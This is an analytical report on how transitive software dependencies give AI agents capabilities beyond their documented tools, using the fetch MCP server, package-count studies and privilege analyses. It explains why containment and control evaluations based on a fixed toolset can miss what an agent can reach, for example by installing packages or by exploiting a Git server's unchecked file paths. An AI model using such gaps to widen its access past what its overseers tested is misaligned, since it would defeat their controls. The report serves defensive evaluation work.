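# Transitive dependencies as a hidden source of capability for AI agents

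## Agent tools, software packages and the fixed-toolset assumption

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a database query. Each tool is software, and nearly all software relies on dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote. Software names its direct dependencies, while a transitive dependency is included only because another dependency needs it. People who test agents for safety usually start from the list of tools. That list doesn't include transitive dependencies, although their code generally runs with the same file and network access as the tool.

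### One tool and the packages beneath it

Anthropic's *mcp-server-fetch 2025.4.7* (2025), for example, is a small tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. It connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. Its one tool, `fetch`, takes a web address and returns the page's contents as simplified text. The agent can also set a maximum length, a starting position and whether to get the raw page instead. Anyone documenting an agent that has only this server would write that it can read web pages.

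The fetch server is itself a package, a bundle of code with a name and version number that other software can install. It is hosted on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and a program called a package manager (usually pip) downloads it by name. JavaScript's registry and package manager are both called npm. The server's manifest, the file in which its developers declare direct dependencies, lists seven packages. Requests and httpx download pages, markdownify converts them to Markdown, protego parses the rules that websites publish for automated visitors, and readabilipy extracts the article from the surrounding menus and footers. The mcp package handles the protocol, and pydantic checks data.

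Six of the seven entries give a minimum version and no maximum; only httpx has a maximum. The entry for requests allows version 2.32.3 and anything later, including releases that do not exist yet. In version 0.6.2 Anthropic had declared six dependencies, without httpx, and nobody describing the agent would have had a reason to change the description when httpx was added.

A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, so that a later installation reproduces the earlier one. The setup that Anthropic recommends does not use a lockfile. The uvx command downloads and runs the server in one step, and the sample configuration names the package without specifying a version. Two people who follow the instructions some months apart can therefore run different code under the same tool name.

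The fetch server's seven direct dependencies bring in more packages. The Alan Turing Institute's *readabilipy 0.3.0* (2024) has four dependencies of its own (beautifulsoup4, html5lib, lxml and regex), which makes them transitive dependencies of the server. If the machine already has Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, installing readabilipy also installs Readability.js, Mozilla's article extractor. The list of four Python packages gives no indication of this. These packages, and the links showing which needs which, form the server's dependency graph.

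An installed package does not always run. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, distinguish between the packages a project declares, those the package manager installs and those the program loads when it runs. In their example, a project declares only pandas, a Python library for tables of data, and pip installs five more packages. In JavaScript, three declared packages could lead to more than 140 installed ones, and about 22% of the installed packages went unused in the traced runs. Some packages load only on particular inputs, so a trace of one run cannot show that the rest are never used. Still, a count of installed packages overstates how much inherited code is active at any moment.

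### When inherited code runs

Inherited code can run at installation, at loading, or when something calls it.

Installing a package sometimes only copies files, but it can also run code from the package. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) compared seven package managers and found large differences. When a Python package arrives as source code, pip runs any Python in its `setup.py` file with the user's access. Pip runs no code from a pre-built package when installing it. JavaScript packages can specify shell commands to run before or after installation. The study found no way to run code during installation for Go or Java.

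A package loads when a program executes a statement such as `import readabilipy`. Python then runs the top-level code in the package's files, often in `__init__.py`, before the program calls any of the package's functions. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of 370 Python packages, describes attackers placing their code there. Loading readabilipy also loads its dependencies, which import their own. The rest of the code runs only when called, which for the fetch server means when the agent asks for a page.

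Whether a test of the agent catches a package's code depends partly on when that code runs. Code that runs at installation finishes before the agent's first action, so a test that starts from a ready-made environment will probably miss it. Code that runs only when called may need an input that no test supplies.

Most known malicious packages act at installation. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an early review of malicious packages across several registries, found that 56% start at installation and 43% while the program runs. Of the 846 malicious Python packages in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 580 acted at installation, 161 at loading and 105 when a function was called. Both studies cover only packages that were caught. An install script is probably easier to catch than a trigger deep inside a function, so the true share that act at installation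 may well be lower.

In July, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12 of npm, the JavaScript package manager, which no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the block also covers packages that contain native code to compile but no install script, because npm used to start that build automatically. A project lists its permitted packages in its manifest. According to npm's documentation, global installations and one-off runs have no project manifest, so the user has to give permission another way. The change does not affect code that runs when a package is loaded or one of its functions is called, and attackers will presumably turn to that code instead.

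### The fixed-toolset assumption

To test an agent, a tester gives it a toolset, sets it tasks and records what happens. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends making the tasks and tools realistic, which is sensible but doesn't address the software that the tools depend on. The fixed-toolset assumption is that an agent in use can do only what its toolset allowed during testing. Containment and control evaluations both rely on this assumption. A containment evaluation checks whether an agent stays inside the environment that its operators set for it. A control evaluation checks whether safeguards, such as monitoring or human approval, would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. Both require someone to decide what the agent could attempt, and people would naturally base that decision on the list of tools.

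*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do now with its existing affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers might browse the web to find a calculator. In these terms, the fixed-toolset assumption is that the documented tools are the system's only affordances, and that its reachable capabilities are therefore no larger than its contextual ones.

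Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any proposal to expand a system's affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo, recommends that deployers consider every action an affordance could enable and cut permissions to the minimum the task requires. Following this advice literally for the fetch server would mean reading seven packages, all their direct and indirect dependencies, and each new release of any of them. Probably no one would do this by hand.

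*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes assessing agents by capability instead of by tool. It defines a capability as an action that the system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has. This approach is better suited to inherited code, but it doesn't account for code in a package that runs without any decision by the agent.

### Three routes to an undocumented capability

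Benign code can do more than the tool needs. According to turbohtml's *From readabilipy*, readabilipy's fast path starts a new Node.js process for every document when Node.js is present (turbohtml is a rival library, and its developers have an interest in mentioning this). Starting other programs is more than "read this web page" suggests. An agent that has only the fetch tool controls an address and a few settings, so it can't use this extra power unless some flaw lets a web page steer the Node.js process. If the same agent also has a shell in the same environment, it can import any installed package and call any function in it.

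Some of the excess capability comes from the tool's own code rather than its dependencies. Metorial's *Fetch MCP Server*, a marketplace listing that reproduces the server's description, warns that the server can reach local and internal network addresses. An agent documented as a reader of web pages might therefore also read a company's internal services.

Malicious code in a dependency lets an attacker use the agent's access but doesn't add to what the agent can do. Suppose an attacker published a bad release of requests, and the open-ended version range allowed it to be installed. The attacker's code would run inside the fetch server's process and could read the files and passwords open to that process and send them elsewhere. The agent would learn nothing from this and might not notice it. The operators would still have a breach, and a test of the model's own behaviour would not have predicted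 it.

An agent with a shell and a connection to a package registry can also add packages while it works, which the fetch-only agent cannot do. It can install a network scanner or a browser driver with one command and then use it. The agent gains these capabilities deliberately, but it also exposes itself to attackers, since any package it picks may be malicious or may depend on one that is.

If an agent's documented tools include a shell, the toolset can reasonably be read as including everything the agent installs through it. But the toolset then no longer limits the agent much, and results from a test with a shell and no registry access are little evidence of what the same agent can do with both.

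### When the agent does the installing

*Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* contrasts traditional applications, whose dependency graphs are static, with agents that assemble theirs while running. This slightly overstates the difference, since the fetch server's graph can drift considerably between installations, but agents do change who decides what to install. In the ordinary case that *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes, a user tells a coding agent to set up a project, and the agent reads the instructions, works out the dependencies and runs the installation with the developer's permissions, often without anyone approving the individual commands. According to the same paper, millions of developers also install packages every day without checking the name, source or contents, though a developer at a terminal has at least a chance of noticing an odd name.

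Agents also choose versions partly from memory. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two coding agents on 60 tasks that never mentioned a dependency. Among the runs in which the agent declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose something other than the latest release in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Much of this came from GitHub Actions, a system for automating work on code, where both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 runs. Without those runs, the figures fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent declared an outdated Python or JavaScript package, mainly because both used install commands that look up the latest release. Staleness is an imperfect measure of danger, because old versions keep known flaws but a freshly compromised version is a new one.

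A bigger problem for anyone who wants to review dependencies in advance is that the agent's choice of packages varies between runs. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each of 50 tasks in four programming languages, and it never declared the same set of packages in all three runs of a task. Approving the packages from one run therefore does not cover the next. Claude Code also declared outside packages in about 92% of the tasks that the language's built-in library could have handled, though the prompt's request for a dependency file may have encouraged this.

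Records of real projects are less worrying. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. Three quarters of the added dependencies specified a version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection but counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions, compared with 2,128 in the earlier study. The later study covered more languages, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Different ways of reading the manifests are a more likely cause. The later study also found that agents picked versions with known vulnerabilities slightly more often than humans did (2.46% against 1.64%), although the two groups may have been doing different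 work.

Pull requests are an incomplete record of an agent's capabilities because they show only what the agent proposed to keep. A package that the agent installed to try something out, ran once and deleted doesn't appear in them, even though the agent could do whatever the package allowed while it was installed.

For agents that have passed a test with a stated toolset, the evidence therefore has to show how often the code underneath the tools contains capabilities that nobody responsible has reviewed and that the agent or an attacker could use. It also has to show whether the test result would have been different if the testers had counted those capabilities.

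## How many packages one dependency brings in

The fetch server's manifest declares seven packages but doesn't show how many more those seven bring in. Anyone who wanted to review all the code beneath the server would first need that number. Researchers have measured it for popular packages and whole registries, but hardly at all for agent software. Their averages range from about one package per project to more than 80, partly because they counted different things. All of these figures cover code that is present, whether or not it runs.

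### Counting a dependency graph

The package count is the number of different packages in a dependency graph, leaving out the software itself. Depth is the number of links from the software to a given package, or to the farthest one. The amplification factor compares what the software inherits with what it declares:

amplification factor = transitive dependencies ÷ max(direct dependencies, 1)

The "max" only matters for software with no direct dependencies. It makes the divisor one, so the factor comes out as zero.

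Suppose a tool declares packages A and B, both of which need C, and C needs D. The package count is four, with two direct dependencies (A and B) and two transitive ones (C and D), so the amplification factor is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The depth is 3, the number of links from the tool to D, the farthest package.

If a tool depends on packages A and B, and each brings in C and D, the tool inherits two packages, although someone who looked up A and B separately might expect four. Removing A would remove nothing else, because B still needs C and D. The number of packages a dependency adds therefore depends on what the other dependencies already require. If A and B need incompatible versions of C, npm installs both versions, while pip allows only one per environment.

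Now suppose the developers also declare C, perhaps because their own code has started to call it. The tool still installs the same four packages, but three are now direct and one is transitive, so the amplification factor drops from 1 to 1/3.

### Ten registries compared

The widest recent comparison comes from Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, who took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and used each registry's own package manager to work out everything that a project needs. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

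| Registry | Mean direct | Mean transitive | Mean total | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| CocoaPods (Apple platforms) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

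Arafat's headline finding is that Maven's amplification factor is nearly six times npm's, although npm and Maven projects install about the same number of packages (83.7 and 80.3). The factors differ mainly because the npm projects declare many more packages directly. Someone who has to review all the code needs the total, since the factor only indicates how much of it a reader of the manifest would miss.

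The figure of 24.70 also needs care because Arafat calculated a factor for each project and then averaged the factors. Arafat illustrates it with a Maven project that declares 5.4 packages and inherits 74.9, but 74.9 ÷ 5.4 is about 13.9. If one project declares a single package and inherits 100, and another declares nine and inherits none, their factors are 100 and 0, which average 50. Yet together they declare ten packages and inherit 100, a ratio of 10. Averaging the factors gives a lot of weight to projects with very short manifests, which are common in Java because one line in a manifest can bring in a whole web framework.

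The median Maven project has a factor of only 4. Fourteen of the 50 projects have no dependencies, another fourteen have factors of ten or more, and the highest factor is 198.5. Because the sample is small and the factors vary so much, the 95% confidence interval for the Maven mean runs from 11.8 to 40.9. One project also skews the npm averages. It installs 785 packages, and without it the mean total would fall from 83.7 to about 69.

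A more serious problem is that Arafat counted different kinds of dependency for npm and Maven. The npm figures include development dependencies, which are needed to build or test a project but aren't received by someone who only installs it. The Maven figures cover only what a project needs to compile and run. The npm total therefore probably overestimates how many packages arrive on a user's machine, and it isn't directly comparable with the Maven total.

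Arafat also sampled the two ecosystems differently, choosing Maven packages from the most downloaded and npm packages from those that the most other packages depend on. The latter are often small utilities with few dependencies of their own, and 20 of the 50 npm packages have none.

Some of Arafat's statistics contradict each other. Arafat compares registries with Cliff's delta, which is the share of project pairs in which the first registry's project has the higher factor, minus the share in which it has the lower one, and reports a delta of 0.932 for Go against CocoaPods. But 18 of the 50 Go projects have no dependencies and therefore a factor of zero, which can't be higher than any other project's. The delta could be at most 0.64. This is a reason not to rely on small differences between registries, though it doesn't show that the averages are wrong.

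Arafat concludes that ordinary security practices may be enough for PyPI, because none of the 50 projects studied had a factor (inherited packages divided by declared ones) above ten. That seems a weak argument. A project that declares 20 packages and inherits 30 has a factor of only 1.5, but somebody still has to trust all 50 packages.

### Earlier measurements

npm's reputation for sprawling dependency graphs rests on older work. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, built a graph of all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018 from the registry's metadata, without development dependencies. The average package declared 2.8 others and relied on about 80 in all, from 39 different maintainers. In 2011 the average package had declared 1.3, so a modest rise in declared packages went with a steep rise in inherited ones.

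If the 80 includes direct dependencies, as the definitions suggest, the average npm package declared 2.8 dependencies and inherited about 77 more, a ratio of roughly 28. The same calculation on Arafat's npm averages gives 1.7. Arafat says npm's low amplification challenges the common belief that its many tiny packages make it the worst case, but the amplification is probably low largely because Arafat counts development dependencies and samples popular packages.

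Zimmermann and colleagues report that a package relies on about 80 others on average, and that about 230 others rely on it. By their definitions, these two averages must be equal, because both count the same pairs of packages. Perhaps the two calculations covered different sets of packages.

Many packages share dependencies, so reviewing dependencies is somewhat less daunting than a count of 80 suggests. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that vetting the 1,500 packages with the most dependents would cut an npm package's average number of unvetted direct and indirect dependencies tenfold. Reviewing updates would still take a lot of work, because one new release of each of the top 400 packages adds up to more than 100,000 changed lines.

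The usual figure for Python comes from *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021), in which Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues write that installing a package means trusting 14 others "on average". The 14 is a median, because they calculated that half of packages need at least 14 others. It presumably covers only packages with at least one dependency. Only about 34,000 of the 206,296 packages in the study listed any dependencies in their metadata, so the median for all of PyPI would be zero. The paper also gives an average of 27 for 2019. Both numbers are approximations, because Bagmar and colleagues counted the distinct packages they passed through while searching for the longest path down from each package.

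The PyPI projects in Arafat's sample bring in an average of 10.2 packages, or about 13 excluding the fifth that have no dependencies. Even the higher average is less than half of 27. PyPI's dependency graphs have hardly been shrinking, so the gap more likely exists because Arafat sampled popular packages and used the package manager instead of the registry's incomplete metadata.

*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) covered more than 830,000 packages, again without development dependencies. It left out PyPI and Maven because dependencies there can be determined at installation, which made the available metadata incomplete. Among packages with any dependencies, the median number of direct dependencies was 2 in Cargo, npm and NuGet (the registry for Microsoft's .NET). Half of these packages had a total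 of at least 41 dependencies in Cargo, 27 in NuGet and 21 in npm. These totals include direct dependencies, although Decan and colleagues call them all "transitive". React, a popular library for building web interfaces, had three direct dependencies and twelve inherited ones, an amplification factor of 4.

Of the three figures for npm, 21 is a median, and a few very large dependency graphs pull the mean far above it. The second, 80, is a mean over every package in the registry, including those with no dependencies. The third, 83.7, is a mean over 50 popular packages and includes their development tools, so its closeness to 80 is a coincidence.

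Rust is an even clearer case of the result depending on which packages are sampled. Arafat finds low amplification in Cargo and attributes it to Cargo's strict rules for choosing versions, but in Decan and colleagues' data, Cargo has the highest median of the three registries for which they give one. Cargo may have changed since 2017, but the choice of packages seems at least as likely an explanation. Libraries become popular because other software builds on them, so they tend to sit near the bottom of the dependency graph and have few dependencies of their own. An agent or a tool server sits near the top, so figures for popular libraries probably understate how many packages it inherits.

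Comparing registries by their well-known packages is also unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the core of Spring, a Java web framework, which needs ten other packages, with the JavaScript framework Express, which needs 47. But in Arafat's example of a typical Java project, the package that sets up a web application with Spring also brings in 47. Java can therefore seem to need far fewer packages than JavaScript or as many, depending on which part of Spring one installs.

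### How deep the graphs go

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* does not report dependency depths. Decan and colleagues report them for packages that depend on others but that no other package in the registry depends on. These packages are closer to finished tools than a sample of popular libraries would be. In all seven registries, more than half of them had a dependency graph at least three links deep. More than half reached a depth of at least 5 in npm and at least 6 in Cargo, where a quarter reached 10 or more.

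Depth matters because people tend to check the top of the graph. A careful reviewer of the fetch server might read its manifest and those of the seven packages it lists, which reveals dependencies only to a depth of 2. Decan and colleagues give the example of co, a small JavaScript package that 2,507 packages depended on directly and 51,497 indirectly. For more than half of the indirect dependents, co was at least five links down, so their developers could have read several layers of manifests without seeing its name.

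These depth figures date from January 2017, and there seems to be no newer measurement across several registries. npm has grown a great deal since then, and it is unclear whether its dependency graphs have become deeper or only wider.

### Counts for agent software

OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that people operate through messaging apps, installs from npm and has published counts of its installed packages. OpenClaw's *lighter core sharper claws* reports that a fresh installation contained 645 packages in release 2026.2.26, 438 in 2026.3.31 and 300 in 2026.5.28. OpenClaw's *release performance sweep* counted 371 in release 2026.5.27, so a single release removed 71 packages. Anyone who tested the February release tested an agent with more than twice as many packages as the one people installed three months later.

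DepScope's *openclaw*, a third-party listing, gives 55 direct dependencies for the later release 2026.6.8. If the total stayed near 300, the amplification factor would be about 4.5, and a reader of the manifest would see fewer than one in five of the packages. These figures are rough because they combine data from two releases.

OpenClaw's developers counted each combination of package name and version once, so duplicate copies don't raise the count. In release 2026.5.22 the count was down to 401, but the installation had grown to about a gigabyte, three times its size in late April, because most of the dependency tree now appeared a second time inside OpenClaw's own folder. The developers also switched off install scripts, so the count leaves out anything those scripts would have downloaded.

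The available data on agent frameworks covers only declared dependencies. *ADK Arena* (2026) examined 51 frameworks and found 1,223 dependency entries, or about 24 per framework. Only 35.0% of the entries specified an exact version, and 25.5% set no version limit. Three quarters of the frameworks required pydantic, a data-checking package that the fetch server also uses. If the frameworks followed Arafat's PyPI averages, 24 declared packages would bring in about 35 more, for a total near 60. This is a guess, and the frameworks may well bring in more packages than ordinary Python libraries do.

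The manifests also omit some dependencies, which no package manager can correct. *ADK Arena* found 54 cases in which one framework relied on another outside its tests and examples. In 40 of them, the framework's code imported the other without declaring it. Pip doesn't install an undeclared package, so the import fails unless something else has installed it. When the import works, the framework can do things that can't be predicted from its manifest or a count of its dependencies.

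Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) report a much larger number in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They assembled a reference collection of 48 open-source projects covering every stage of an AI system, from gathering data to running the finished model. The projects declare 4,664 packages and resolve to 11,508. They inherit about 1.5 packages for each one they declare if the 11,508 includes the declared packages, and about 2.5 if it doesn't, but the paper is not clear about which is the case. The ratio is higher when measured in lines of code, with 309 million inherited and 82.6 million in the 48 projects themselves.

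The true total is probably higher, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for the parts written in C and C++. But no single agent installs the whole collection. Much of it is infrastructure for running software on many machines, and model providers run a good deal of the rest on systems the agent can't access. The figure is an estimate of what the AI industry as a whole relies on, so it shouldn't be quoted as the number of packages installed with an agent.

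A count would be most useful for tool servers, but nobody seems to have published one that includes transitive dependencies. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) extracted the declared dependencies from the code of many servers and ranked the most common libraries in each language. Nearly all the Java servers use Spring, so their dependency graphs are probably among the larger ones. A typical Python server may be closer in size to the fetch server, with a handful of declared packages and a few dozen in all, though this is also a guess.

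A complete count of the dependencies in an agent's own package still omits those of its tool servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that applications have no standard manifest for the tool servers they use. To count all the code an agent depends on, someone has to search its configuration and source code for the servers, then work out a separate dependency graph for each one.

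## What inherited code can do

A package count doesn't show what any of the packages could do. A package that sorts lists and one that starts other programs each add one to the total, and both normally run with the same access to files and the network.

### Why packages share the program's access

When a program loads a package, the package's code becomes part of the program's process, the operating system's unit for a running program. The operating system grants privileges, such as access to files or the network, to the process as a whole. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes how this affects Go, whose compiler merges all of a program's packages into a single file. The operating system can detect that the program opened a network connection, but not which package opened it. If one package needs the network, any restriction on the process has to allow network access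 for every package.

In Node.js, every loaded package has the application's access to files and the network, and can also modify other packages (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, 2021). A program can limit this by adding a permission system, such as *NodeShield* (2025), that restricts packages individually.

A package holds far more privileges than its own code uses. A date formatter loaded into the fetch server could read any file that the server can read, even if its current code never opens one. The unused privileges have no effect while the code is benign, but an attacker who takes over the package can use every privilege it holds.

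### Tracing calls to sensitive functions

To find the privileges that code uses (many researchers call them "capabilities" or "permissions"), analysts first list the standard functions that access files, the network or other programs. They then map the function calls in a package and its dependencies as a call graph, and search it for paths that end at a listed function. In log4j-core, a Java logging package, `ConfigurationSource.fromUri()` creates a `FileInputStream`, which opens a file. If another package calls `fromUri()`, it also has a path to reading files, even though its own code doesn't read them directly.

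Call graphs include some calls that never happen and omit some that do. When a program writes to a stream, the analysis may be unable to determine whether the data goes to a file or only to memory. A conservative tool includes both possibilities, so it reports some file access that never happens. Calls can be missing when a program uses reflection to choose a function by name while it runs, because the name may come from a settings file that the analysis never reads.

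### Sensitive functions in Java packages

In *What's in a Package?* (2024, revised 2026), Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues applied this method to Java. They listed 227 sensitive functions, drawn mainly from Java's documentation, fixes for known vulnerabilities and published examples of security weaknesses. They sorted the functions into 15 groups, such as reading files, opening network sockets, starting other programs and reflection. They checked their list against 11 functions that recur in earlier researchers' lists. It contained nine, and they added a tenth.

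The list of "sensitive" calls includes checking whether a file exists, writing a log message and encrypting data, so a package can make many of them without doing anything that would worry an agent's testers.

Rahman and colleagues chose 45 widely used packages, whose dependency trees contain 1,210 packages in 30,772 versions. In half of those versions (50.2%), the package's own code calls none of the 227 sensitive functions, and only 2.6% of versions use more than ten of the groups these functions are sorted into. Reflection is the most common group, and five reflection functions account for about a third of all sensitive calls. This is a problem because call graphs can't follow reflection to the code it runs.

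Across 4,183 versions of the 45 packages, the average version makes 72 sensitive calls itself and inherits 168 more from its dependencies. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a 2.3-fold increase, but the total of 240 is 3.3 times 72. Repeated calls to the same function also inflate these numbers. When the researchers counted each function only once per package in the latest versions of 34 packages, dependencies multiplied the total by 1.8 to 2.6, depending on the analysis tool. This count is probably the better measure of access, since repeated calls to the same function add no new privilege.

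Packages that do similar jobs can differ widely. In dependency injection, a framework creates the parts of a program and gives each part the others it needs. (These "dependencies" are parts of one program, not packages.) The study's figures for four such frameworks are:

| Package | Functions, own code | Functions, with dependencies | Groups, own code | Groups, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
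| dagger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| guice | 19 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| spring-beans | 29 | 40 | 6 | 7 |
| spring-context | 28 | 53 | 6 | 10 |

Dagger reaches none of the 15 groups, while spring-context reaches ten. At least four of those ten come only from spring-context's dependencies, so a developer who read every line of spring-context's own code would not find them.

Much of the difference comes from design. Dagger generates the connecting code when developers build the program, while Spring works out the connections as the program runs. Reflection makes up 368 of spring-context's 429 sensitive calls. Some of dagger's access has moved to the developer's machine, where its generator runs as a separate package, and the study did not count it because it left out build tools. Spring-context also does more than dependency injection. Still, a team that needs only dependency injection could keep ten groups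 of privileges out of its running program by choosing dagger.

The main results come from a proprietary tool made by Endor Labs, a security company, so Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis of 34 packages' own code with OPAL, an open-source tool. Both tools found no sensitive calls in the same six packages. Their package rankings had a correlation of 0.99, and their results matched in 95.9% of cases on whether a package uses a particular group. Within OPAL, a more precise method of resolving uncertain calls removed only about 3% of the functions found. The comparisons between packages therefore don't seem to depend on one tool. But neither tool can detect what a program reaches through reflection, so the matching results don't show that the totals are complete.

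The researchers also contacted 7,785 developers whose projects use these packages. Of the 110 who answered, 44.6% said they would consider this kind of information when choosing a dependency, and 41.8% said it would not have changed their decision. One was surprised that jackson-core, which reads and writes JSON data, had anything to do with the network. The response rate was only 1.4%, and the survey probably attracted people who already cared about security, so the share of all developers who would use the information may be lower.

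### Privileges in Go and JavaScript

Google (2023) released Capslock, which traces calls to privileged functions in Go. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* presents a sample project with 45 packages, for which the tool reports file access, network access and the ability to start other programs. The ability to start other programs comes from go-git, which sometimes runs the separate git program. These capabilities make sense for that project, but the developers would have had trouble working them out from a list of package names.

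Google also runs Capslock on public Go packages. In *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, McClintock and Dethridge report that 9% of them have a transitive dependency that uses `os/exec`, the standard package for starting other programs. Starting other programs is one of the most powerful privileges, because the program may be a shell. They also found that fewer than 2% of version updates add a new privilege, so an unexpected addition is a useful warning sign.

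Ferreira and colleagues studied all of npm, then about 600,000 packages. They inferred that 31.9% of packages need no privileges, while 58.7% need a permission they call "all", which covers language features that could defeat any finer restriction, such as running text as code or altering JavaScript's built-in objects. The 58.7% consists of 21.9% that use such features themselves and 36.8% that only inherit the permission from their dependencies.

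The 58.7% is probably too high. The researchers counted a package as needing every permission its dependencies need, even if it never calls the relevant code. Their analysis also wrongly assigned "all" to seven of the 30 packages they checked by hand. The figures for direct use are lower, at 15.6% of packages for files, 4.7% for the network and 2.1% for other programs.

### Code that never runs

A path in a call graph shows only that a call is possible. *FIKA* (2026) counts code as reachable only if at least one real run also follows the path. By that standard, a lot of the code that a given program inherits does nothing.

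Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, analysed about three million Java package versions. About a third had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, but fewer than 1% had a call path to the vulnerable code. The researchers treated every non-private function as a possible starting point, which should have produced more paths than a real program would use. Vulnerable code with no call path to it also explains many of the false alarms that *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found in vulnerability scanners.

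Whole packages can go unused too. *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages* (2024) examined 91 server-side JavaScript packages with 50,488 dependencies in total, and found that the programs never accessed 50.6% of those dependencies while running. The unused share was 13.8% for direct dependencies and 51.3% for transitive ones.

These results are a good reason not to measure danger by counting packages. They are less reassuring about privileges, because a known vulnerability usually affects a few functions, while file access may occur in many places. Code that is idle in one program may also be essential in another. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes an experiment that removed the parts of Java libraries that a particular workload did not use, which made up 68% of their compiled code. Of 988 projects that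 relied on the libraries, 19% then failed to compile or failed their tests.

An analysis can also be wrong about what is unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked such results by running two Python programs. Their analysis, based on a tool called Joern, had found no path to 123 functions in asciinema, a terminal recorder, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Adding four missing links to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

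Those error rates don't apply to Python in general, because the researchers picked two programs for which Joern and a hand-made call graph disagreed, and tested the programs' own code, not their dependencies. But they cite a comparison across 39 Python projects in which the call graphs from PyCG, another tool, contained only 49% of the calls observed in real runs.

Compiled code causes further gaps in call graphs. The fetch server's transitive dependency lxml does much of its work in C, which an ordinary Python call graph doesn't cover. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) joins Python call graphs to those of compiled libraries so that the search can follow calls from one into the other.

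### Code that runs before anything calls it

An install script runs before the program starts, so no path from the program's entry points leads to it. Under older versions of npm, such scripts ran even for packages the program never used, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that the scripts had the user's operating-system permissions.

In 2018, attackers published a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a widely used JavaScript code checker. Its install script stole users' npm credentials, and the attack affected about 4,500 accounts. Ferreira and colleagues found that the previous release had needed no privileges, so a privilege analysis of that release would not have revealed any risk.

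Code that runs on import is harder to classify. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cover this case by treating the top-level code of every file as an entry point, but an analysis that starts only from public functions would miss it. The equivalent in Go is an `init` function, which runs automatically. Capslock's example is malicious code from a 2022 attack, in which a small `init` function read environment variables, sent them over the network and executed remote commands.

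If a JavaScript program never loads a dependency, that dependency's load-time code can't run, so evidence that packages go unused is a fair reason to discount their risk. That reason no longer holds if a package changes, because reachability results describe only the analysed code. An attacker who publishes a new release can put malicious code on a path that already runs. Low reachability is therefore good evidence about accidental flaws but very weak evidence about future compromised packages.

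### What an agent gains from inherited code

The effect of inherited code on an agent's own capabilities should be measured by what it adds to the documented toolset. An agent with an unrestricted shell can already read any file open to its user account, contact any server and start any program. A library that runs under the same account and in the same environment gives it no further access, so such an agent would gain none from spring-context's ten groups of privileges.

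An agent with only narrow tools may gain a lot from inherited code, because its documented access is small while the process behind each tool often has all of the user's access. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines this undocumented access for files as the reads and writes that someone could cause by choosing a tool's inputs but that the tool's description and setup don't justify.

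Anthropic's Git tool server is one example. Its `git_add` tool marks changed files in a project for the next saved version, and it passed file names to the GitPython library without checking that the files were inside the project. Someone who controlled the file name could add a file from elsewhere on the machine, such as one containing passwords. A second tool, which shows the pending changes, would then return the file's contents. GitPython worked as intended, and the fault was the missing check in the server. But an agent documented as managing one project could read files outside it.

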